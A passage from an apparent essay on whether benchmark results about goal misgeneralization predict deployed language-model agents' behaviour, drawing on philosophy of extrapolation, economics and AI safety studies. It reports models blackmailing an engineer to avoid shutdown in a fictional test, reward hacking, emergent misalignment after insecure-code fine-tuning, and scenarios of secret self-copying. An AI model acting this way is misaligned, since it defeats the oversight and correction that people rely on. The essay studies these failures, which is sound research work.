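Mook adds that artificiality sometimes strengthens a conclusion. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers intended, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. If a correct reward isn't enough in a simple game, a vaguer one is unlikely to be enough elsewhere. But this reasoning works only where the artificial setting was easier than reality. CoinRun was harder in another respect, because the coin was at the end of every training level and few real correlations are that consistent.

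### The extrapolator's circle

To defend a prediction about a target, one needs to know how closely the target resembles the experiment. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel called the difficulty of learning this the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can't learn enough by studying the target directly. But to justify the extrapolation, they must show that the experiment and the target are alike in the ways that matter, and anyone who knew that much about the target might not need the experiment.

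One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that people who know less about the two settings have fewer reasons for doubt, so ignorance makes the extrapolation look better justified. People use simple induction when they apply a benchmark result to a language-model agent because nobody has shown that it fails there.

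Reweighting the results does not break the circle either. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which two settings can differ: the mix of cases, the strength of a factor's influence, and the causal structure. Reweighting corrects only for the mix. If the effect of a treatment is b + gW, where W is some feature of the case, b is the effect when W is zero, and g is how much the effect changes per unit of W, then reweighting can correct for a different distribution of W but not for a different b or g.

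The invented comparison of training methods A and B from the previous section fits this formula. Let W be 0 for easy cases and 1 for hard ones. For a switch from A to B, b is −10 percentage points and g is 30. With 80% hard cases, B led by 14 points. If g were only 10 in deployment, the average change would be −10 + 10 × 0.8 = −2 points, and the developer should have stayed with A. But to measure g in deployment, the developer would have to try both methods on deployed agents in easy and hard cases, and that experiment would show which method was better without the benchmark.

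Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, and his main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers could find, in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and nobody could ethically test the poison on humans. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, and even faster in mice. The rat was evidently the better model for humans, because mice detoxified the poison very effectively in the second phase while rats and humans did not, and because aflatoxin produced the same kind of mutation in live rats and in human cells in a dish.

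The researchers didn't have to trace the whole process in humans. Steel advises comparing the stages where important differences are likely, preferably a late stage through which any effect must pass. If the cause's influence reaches that stage, no earlier difference has blocked it.

Training has a bottleneck of this sort, because a misleading correlation in an early round can affect an agent's later behaviour only through the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) left after the last round. A developer could plant a known proxy early and test at the end whether the model still responds to it, without working out what each round in between did. The result would apply only to that proxy, since another might persist more or less strongly.

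Khosrowi objects that process tracing worked for aflatoxin because people had already been exposed and fallen ill, so the question was what had caused the illness. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the target. Free bed nets, for instance, reduce malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them as fishing nets. Where nobody has handed out nets, there are no data on how people there would use them. Similarly, there are no data on how a new training method affects a deployed agent until someone has trained one with it. The aflatoxin researchers also knew a good deal beforehand about how the mechanism varied between species, and nobody has comparable knowledge about language models.

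Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately. Before distributing any nets, researchers can check whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes. They can also ask residents what they would do with a free net, although residents may misjudge or misreport it. A similar partial test is possible for the regret-based training methods described earlier, which use an estimate of regret to find tasks where the proxy and the goal conflict. Before training, a developer could check whether the estimate finds such tasks among an agent's real ones. The method will probably fail there if the estimate misses them, but finding them would still leave the rest of the mechanism untested.

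Unlike toxicologists, developers can run a copy of an agent in isolation. The extrapolator's circle therefore matters most for situations they cannot safely stage and agents nobody has built yet.

### Supporting factors

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie argue that a cause usually produces its effect only with the help of other factors, and that a successful trial shows only that the policy worked where those factors were present. Anyone who wants to use the policy elsewhere needs evidence that the same factors are present there. For example, smaller classes helped pupils in a Tennessee trial, but when California cut class sizes quickly statewide, it ran short of qualified teachers and classrooms, and the results were disappointing.

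Methods that do well on constructed benchmarks also depend on supporting factors. Deep feature reweighting needs a network whose earlier layers already encode the intended feature. GroupDRO needs a group label for each training example. Waterbirds has these labels because its makers chose the backgrounds. To label groups for an agent that edits software or books travel, someone would have to think of the possible proxies and record which were present in each training task.

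Cartwright's demand partly avoids the circle, because one can check for these factors without already knowing how well the method will work. Khosrowi replies that the same factor may play a different role in the new place. Supplementary teaching might help pupils review their lessons in one school but lead classmates to look down on them in another. The role of human ratings could also change. A rater who sees a whole photograph can give a classifier the right label, but one who sees only an agent's final report may reward a report that merely looks good.

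A policy can also destroy a factor it depended on. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice crops a year. At first, rich and poor both gained. Then landowners found that two harvests made it profitable to rent machines instead of hiring labourers, and the poorer villagers lost wages. Something similar could happen if users check an agent's work carefully during a trial and stop once they trust it.

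### Whether laboratory results hold in the field

Economists have argued about how well laboratory results predict behavior outside the lab. Levitt and List (2007) contend in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* that laboratory games can exaggerate how generous people are. They list five influences on behavior besides money: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, who takes part and the size of the stakes. In one experiment they cite, 46% of participants gave a stranger at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. They acknowledge that other data cast doubt on this result.

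The best-known comparison of laboratory and field behavior in experimental economics is List (2006), a study of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although no rule required it. List then sent buyers to a card show without telling the dealers about the experiment. When a buyer couldn't have the card graded or was unlikely to return, price and quality were hardly related. VoxEU reports that some months after an independent grading service started, dealers did give better cards for higher prices, especially local dealers with a reputation to build.

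Levitt and List remark that few scientists would expect observation to affect whether uranium emits particles. A bird classifier likewise gives the same label whether or not it is being tested. But a language model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two, as people may when they are watched. Concerns about the effects of observation therefore apply much more to agents than to the classifiers that supply most of the benchmark results.

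*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarizes a reply by the economist Colin Camerer. He argued that the five influences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them to match a particular setting. He saw no evidence that results from experiments matched this way fail to carry over. One field comparison that supports his view is Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt's study of Brazilian fishers. Those who cooperated more in a laboratory game also used nets and traps with larger holes, which let young animals escape.

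The dealer and fisher results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns the level of a behavior and the second concerns how individuals rank. Dealers were less generous at the card show than they had been in the laboratory, while the game roughly predicted which fishers would cooperate more than others at work. Levitt and List also cite less encouraging evidence on rankings, including a study that found little correlation between altruism in a laboratory game and donations to a tree-planting charity.

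Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute is irrelevant, because most laboratory economists want to know the direction of an effect, not its size. Levitt and List themselves accept that directions probably carry over. For the direction to carry over, the outcome must always move the same way when the treatment increases, and no other difference between the settings may reverse this. For the size to carry over, the effect must also be linear and independent of the other causes.

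This helps with the third claim, that one training method is better than another, because that claim is about direction. It doesn't help with the fourth, which is about the rate of failure. But even the weaker conditions can fail for training methods. A different mix of cases reversed the ranking of A and B, and the ranking of real methods changed between Waterbirds and NICO++.

Psychologists have measured how often laboratory results hold in the field. In 1999, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Gregory Mitchell's larger 2012 comparison, quoted in Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019), covered 217 pairs of results. Laboratory findings about work and organizations predicted field results best, while findings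 from social psychology changed sign most often. Large effects carried over more reliably than medium or small ones.

The success rate varied so much within psychology that we can't assume it applies to machine learning. The finding about large effects may be more useful. If it holds for training methods, GroupDRO's 26-point gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds is a much more reliable guide than a one-point difference between two good methods.

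### How the test sites were chosen

An experiment measures an effect among its participants, who may not be typical. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, use the example of Head Start, an American preschool programme. Parents who expect it to help their child may be more likely to enrol. If they are right, the programme will do more for the children who enrol than it would for others. Randomly assigning participants to treatment and control groups doesn't solve this, because everyone in both groups agreed to take part.

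The same thing can happen with places. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Hunt Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomized trials of a programme that sent American households reports on their energy use. Predictions based on the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at later ones. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Successful replication across the first ten sites did not prevent the error because those sites were all unusual in the same way.

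Benchmark makers openly select datasets on which ordinary training fails, as Bell and colleagues require. Suppose it fails on 20 tasks out of 100, and a new method raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points on those tasks but lowers it by 2 points on the other 80. On benchmarks drawn from the 20, the average gain is 20 points. Over all 100 tasks, it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 points. Chance can add to this selection bias. If the makers judge each task by a single training run, some tasks will be included only because that run was unlucky, and training the same network again would seem to help.

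Choosing benchmarks where ordinary training fails is reasonable for testing whether a method fixes that failure, but the average gain should not be read as a forecast for tasks in general. Claiming only that the method helps where ordinary training fails in this way avoids most of the bias. A developer who relies on that narrower claim still has to find out whether ordinary training fails this way on the agent in question.

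### Arguing without a graph

Pearl and Bareinboim's complaint about unstated assumptions is fair, but Levitt and List also argue for the direction in which some threats to external validity bias the result. If scrutiny makes people more generous, and volunteers are more eager to please than most people, then generosity measured in the laboratory is an upper bound on generosity outside it. One can reach that conclusion without a causal graph or knowing how large either effect is.

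The aflatoxin research supports a bound in the other direction. Rats had less of the relevant DNA damage than human cells did, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound for humans. He adds that the research compared live rats with human cells in a dish, which might explain the difference.

Benchmarks for training methods are chosen to leave room for improvement, which probably inflates the measured gains, so a large gain on Waterbirds may shrink elsewhere. A method that achieves nothing on such tasks is unlikely to achieve much on tasks with less room, so a failure on a benchmark can be more informative than a success. This holds only if no other difference between the benchmark and the agent has the opposite effect. For instance, a large language model might already recognize many features that a small image network never learned, and a method that uses them could work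 better in the agent than on the benchmark. With two opposing effects of unknown size, the benchmark result sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gain in the agent.

Experiments between the laboratory and the field can help. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a sequence of four designs. The first studies students in a laboratory, the second replaces them with people from the market of interest, the third adds the real goods and tasks, and the fourth takes place in that market, with participants unaware that they are in an experiment. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) argues for using all four together, because the laboratory provides control that field experimenters can't create.

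Researchers could do the same with a benchmark by first replacing the small network with a language model, then replacing the toy tasks with real ones, and then adding the tools the agent will use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how AI affects its users, recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. A sequence of studies shows which change matters. If method B keeps its lead with the new model and the real tasks but loses it when the researchers add the tools, they know where a selection diagram needs a marker, even if they can't draw the rest of it.

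## How the training and use of deployed agents differ from the benchmarks

The third premise, that misgeneralization has the same causes in benchmarks and deployed agents, can fail in two ways. A condition such as a conspicuous proxy may be more or less common in deployment, or the mechanism itself may differ. Reweighting the benchmark results can correct only for the first. Much of the recent evidence on which difference matters comes from studies of language models, often by the companies that train them.

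### Misleading features that nobody planted

Developers of a language model usually don't know which misleading features their data contain, whereas the one in Waterbirds was chosen deliberately. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such features in post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. In the data of Tülu 3, an open model, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes answered formally worded requests with code, even when the task was about language.

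Another dataset, of about 11,000 prompts, taught Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts asked when someone had invented a thing they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer trick questions, or added questions about real inventors, the false denials became less common, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

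A few levels with the coin in a different place had a similar effect in CoinRun. So far the mechanism looks like the one in the benchmarks. A feature occurs with a behaviour in training, the model learns the link, and exceptions weaken it. But a language model's training data contain many more such features, at unknown frequencies, and reweighting could correct for them only if someone had listed them.

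Search programs can find some of the unknown proxies. SURF, built by Murray and colleagues, composes prompts from random combinations of features, has a language model grade the answers, and then focuses on the features most associated with failures. It found misplaced rebuttals in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because SURF searches for failures, its results don't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. The program in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) flags unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one investigation, it traced a coding error to misleading parameter names. Developers can build benchmarks for the proxies these programs find, but any proxy the search misses remains unaccounted for.

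Later training may not remove a model's reliance on a misleading feature. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX typesetting code, and 65% of the answers use a Python library that the finished model can't run. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test questions without changing their content. The model then used the library 50% more often, made up the library's output, and got fewer answers right. The habit remained after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics. Their preliminary evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen such habits, so a developer can't tell from the earlier data alone how strong a habit will be after training.

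### The goblin habit

A model's habit can also change the data that later models train on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that began in November 2025 with complaints that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming.

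Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from outputs produced under the instructions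 to outputs produced without them.

The habit then came back through the training data. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found the same tic with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding agent, Codex.

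This is a spurious correlation in the sense that creature words went along with a high reward in one part of training but don't make answers better elsewhere. It resembles Colored MNIST more than Waterbirds because using the misleading feature raised the training score. It differs from CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong thing. OpenAI's reward was flawed because it favoured goblins when it was meant to favour playfulness.

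Calling the result a wrong goal would be a stretch. A goal explains why a system takes different actions in different circumstances to reach the same outcome, and OpenAI does not report that any model steered a conversation towards goblins or found a way around an obstacle to mentioning them. The rule "use creature metaphors when being playful" predicts the behaviour just as well as a goal would, and Orseau and colleagues use the term "device" for a system described by such a rule. The case is therefore good evidence about how a learned association spreads through training, but little evidence about how agents acquire goals.

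When a model's outputs are used to train later models, they can change how common a feature is in the training data. This doesn't happen in a benchmark with a fixed training set. Developers may be able to correct for the change by reweighting the data, but they need to measure the feature's frequency again before each round of training. Suppose that 1% of responses contain a tic, and that each round trains on the previous round's outputs and increases the tic's share by half. After five rounds the share is 7.6%, so reweighting by the original 1% would be badly wrong.

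The transfer between conditions is harder to fix, because a reward given under the Nerdy instructions changed the rate in ordinary conversations. Testing a model trained without that reward would have given the wrong rate, even if the test covered only ordinary conversations.

### What safety training leaves behind

An agent's behaviour may also depend on what it learned before post-training. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other parts of post-training had caused it, or safety training had left gaps. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, and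 in an unfamiliar situation the model seems to have relied on what it had learned about how AI systems behave from its general training text, which probably included a good deal of science fiction.

Two experiments support this. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A bird classifier has learned nothing about how AI characters behave, so its failures have a different mechanism.

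*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models that had learned reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the training tasks) and had become misaligned in other ways as a result. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that safety training based on human feedback then eliminated these models' misalignment in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some agentic tests.

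Suppose a model misbehaved in 40% of both chats and agentic tasks before safety training, and afterwards in none of the chats and 28% of the agentic tasks. If agentic tasks make up 10% of its use, the overall rate after training is 2.8%. If they make up 90%, it is about 25%. A developer who tested both can correct for this difference by weighting the results to match actual use, but one who tested only chats would calculate a rate of zero for any mix.

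Dubiński and colleagues showed how easily a test can miss remaining misalignment. They studied a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on topics unrelated to code. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models a standard set of questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

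The look of a coding task went along with bad behaviour in training, and it later brought out bad behaviour on questions where it should have been irrelevant. The makers of constructed benchmarks build in a similar correlation on purpose. But a classifier that relies on water answers "waterbird", one of the two labels it learned, whereas the Python format set off kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the training data. A benchmark might therefore help predict that a model will respond to a cue, but not how serious the response will be.

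Dubiński and colleagues also came close to the test suggested earlier, in which a developer plants a proxy in an early round of training and looks for it after the last one. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. When given the coding instruction, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Most of the effect had gone, unlike in the agentic tests of MacDiarmid and colleagues. At least two differences between the studies could explain this. Dubiński and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning, and they tested it with questions instead of agentic tasks.

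The effect of a remedy can depend on how the model is trained. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that it is less likely to behave badly in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues tried it while training GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong trivia answers. When they later repeated the training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. This distinction doesn't arise in classifier benchmarks, because their examples come from people or photographs.

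### Good behaviour that carried over

Training in one setting can also help in very different ones. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning to invented conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, on only the standard data. The model trained on the invented conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice.

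The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Scores on a test of deceptive tool use improved, although the trait training hadn't targeted tool use. In a stricter experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of reward hacking in code. Scores on health evaluations also improved when health and science conversations were left out.

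These results refute any general rule that safety training affects only the domain where it took place. They give weaker support for relying on constructed benchmarks, because the transfer was between tasks for one large language model, not from a small network to a large one. A developer who worries about a particular proxy can't tell from an average over 53 evaluations whether the model still relies on it. Across OpenAI's models, the mean rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was only 0.107. The trait-trained model also held up better when the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, but the comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, so the trait training may not be the reason.

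Kutasov and colleagues also found transfer from chat to agentic tasks, which may depend on what the training examples contain. They first trained on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in dilemmas much like those in the test. This reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. Chats in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas worked as well with 3 million tokens (fragments of words) as the test-like scenarios did with about 85 million, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

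Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the test was close to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so the low rate was a poor guide to its behavior there.

The result of a training stage also depends on the model it starts from. Anthropic has reported on its Alignment Science Blog that if a model first trains on a specification of its intended behaviour, later fine-tuning on simple one-turn conversations can improve its conduct in complex agentic settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded wrong answers caused substantially more misalignment in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training. Brown and Young's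 maze agents, which kept preferences from their first round of training, are a simple case of the same dependence. A result from a network that has not been through a deployed agent's other training stages therefore needs a caveat about whether the same mechanism operates in the agent. Benchmark makers could remove part of this difference by starting from a model that has been through those stages.

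### The software around the model

An agent's behaviour depends on its scaffold as well as its training. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context, which includes the users, the kind of task and the oversight arrangements. They imagine two clinics that use the same model. In one, it answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while in the other the scaffold makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both clinics, so it can't establish how either system behaves.

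The argument is valid, but it shows only that a scaffold can matter. To see whether it does, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four different system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), which produced 180 transcripts. One system prompt set up a plain chatbot. The others told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its assumptions and uncertainties so that the user could check the answer. Two raters who didn't know which system prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on clarification, on the user's control over the process and on help with checking.

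The last of the four system prompts raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for help with checking from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four. Anyone who expected the effect measured in Claude to appear in GPT-4o would have been wrong, and changing the mix of prompts would not have corrected the error. However, the experiment varied only instructions and left out memory, tools and long tasks. It also scored how helpfully the models dealt with users, not what goals they pursued.

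*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that scaffolds often matter less than this on average. Gringras ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three common scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin he had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, which splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the share by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

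The map-reduce result arose because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering open-ended questions instead. Gringras found separately that switching between the two formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks he compared, although he also had to score the formats differently. A developer who knows that a scaffold changes the format can test the model in the new format, so this part of the difference can be fixed.

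Some models show much larger effects than the averages. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which average to a gain of only 1 point. A new combination of model and scaffold therefore needs its own test, even if the scaffold made little difference to other models.

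### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a language model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. In the paper's example, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent at that company would instead find the news in an email, among chat messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and would not be told that it could copy itself.

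They identify four differences between the two situations:

- The agent's input is longer and messier, and it often has to infer the important facts.
- It can build complicated plans out of simple actions, where a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers.
- It sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- Its scaffold adds memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model processes information.

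Benchmark makers can vary the first two and reweight the results. The last two affect how one step leads to the next, so they are more likely to change the mechanism. A bird classifier resembles an agent even less than a questionnaire does, because it only chooses between two labels.

Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when they run as agents, which is the most relevant evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite. Some of their other evidence shows that agents can do more, but not that they pursue different goals. For example, tools raised one model's accuracy on a set of questions to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question empirical.

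They make the same argument about safety training, which mostly compares short text answers and so might not carry over to agents. What happened with Claude 4 fits that prediction, but the success of the advice chats shows that the failure isn't inevitable. They add that training inside one scaffold may not be enough, because customers put the same model into scaffolds its developer has never seen.

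### Longer tasks

Agents now also work for much longer than any benchmark described so far requires. Part of the effect is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to take an unwanted action. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking one at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1% in a task of 10 steps and 63% in a task of 1,000. A developer can calculate the risk for the longer task from a short test, provided that the rate per step stays the same.

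Results from short benchmarks may well not transfer to agents that carry out long tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that language models make more mistakes when their earlier responses already contain some, so the thousandth step can be riskier than the tenth. A short benchmark doesn't include those later steps, so it can't measure how the error rate changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

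## What behaviour in tests reveals about a goal

A developer can avoid many of these differences by testing the deployed agent itself, with its own training history, scaffold and long tasks. The argument still depends on the fourth premise, that the agent's behaviour in tests reveals its goal. This premise can fail even for an agent that doesn't react to being tested, if the tests leave out the situations in which two goals would lead to different behaviour. It can also fail if the agent responds to the test itself, or to what it expects its grader to reward.

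### Predicting an agent that ignores the test

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its choices in a familiar one. They treat the agent as if it had a world model (a structural causal model of its surroundings) and chose whatever that model predicts will bring the highest average utility. They make no claim about how the agent works internally.

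The observer sees the agent's decisions and their consequences, but not its world model. To connect the agent's behaviour to its world model, Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision available there. This is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and reward in that environment, because wrong predictions would have reduced its reward.

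They then define two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every world model that fits the evidence. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

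In their main example, an agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome, and it is 1 for 40% of patients and 0 for the rest. The agent is grounded, so it knows exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the earlier observations but predict different success rates for the new patients:

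| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an agent with the second will choose treatment 0. An agent's past behaviour can't show which model it has. In 60% of the earlier patients Z was 0, and nobody saw how those patients would have responded if Z had been 1.

Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after an intervention that sets Z to a value z. Let c be what the agent knows about the case, and let P_d stand for the probabilities observed under decision d. Three quantities matter for each decision: p_d = P_d(c, z), the share of cases that matched both c and z; m_d, the average utility in those cases; and q_d = 1 − P_d(z), the share of cases where Z had another value. The observer can rule out decision d′ if and only if there is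 another decision d for which

m_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) > (m_d′ p_d′ + q_d′) / (p_d′ + q_d′)

The left side is the lowest average utility that d could have after the change, and the right side is the highest that d′ could have. If the agent knows nothing special about the case and Y is always 0 or 1, the condition becomes

P_d(z, Y = 1) − P_d′(z, Y = 1) > 1 − P_d′(z)

The left side is d's lead over d′ among cases where Z already had the value z, as a share of all cases. This lead has to be larger than the share of cases where Z had another value, since all of those might go badly under d and well under d′. In the medical example, treatment 1 had a lead of 20 percentage points, but 60% of patients had the other blood pressure. After the change, treatment 1 could therefore be as much as 40 points worse than treatment 0 or as much as 80 points better, so the observer can't tell which treatment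 would be better.

Suppose instead that Z was already 1 for 90% of patients, and that treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 50%. Across all patients, this gives treatment 1 a lead of 72 − 45 = 27 points. The 10% of patients with the other blood pressure can reduce that lead by at most 10 points, so treatment 1 is at least 17 points better in any world model that fits the data, and the agent will choose it. As with the gaps in benchmark coverage discussed earlier, the agent's choice is predictable when the unobserved cases are too few to reverse the result.

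Observing the agent in several environments narrows the bounds. But if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed and nobody can specify how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long the record of past behaviour. This is a serious limit for agents that work on open-ended tasks, where developers rarely know in advance what will change.

### What the bounds assume about the goal

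The main assumptions behind the bounds are that a causal world model can describe the agent's behaviour, that the agent is grounded, that it maximizes expected utility, and that the observer knows which utility it maximizes. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax most of these. For instance, if the world model's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the worst cases in the medical example fall from −40 and −80 points to −55 and −88. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when another beats it by more than some threshold.

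The fourth assumption, that the agent pursues the utility its developers measure, is the hardest to grant here because it is the very point in question. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that uses its own measure of a healthy patient, Y′, instead of the intended measure, Y. If Y′ is also 1 at least 90% of the time when Y is 1 in the familiar environment, the worst cases are −64 and −82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how Y′ relates to Y, past behaviour is no help and the worst case is −100 points.

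The observer can never rule out a decision from that one-sided assumption alone, because the bound, 0.9 × P_d(z, Y = 1) − 1, is negative whatever the data. An agent that counted every patient as healthy would satisfy the assumption and would have no reason to prefer one treatment to another. The observer also needs to assume that Y′ is usually 0 when Y is 0. If that also holds 90% of the time, the guaranteed lead in the invented hospital shrinks from 17 points to about 5, but the observer can still predict the agent's choice.

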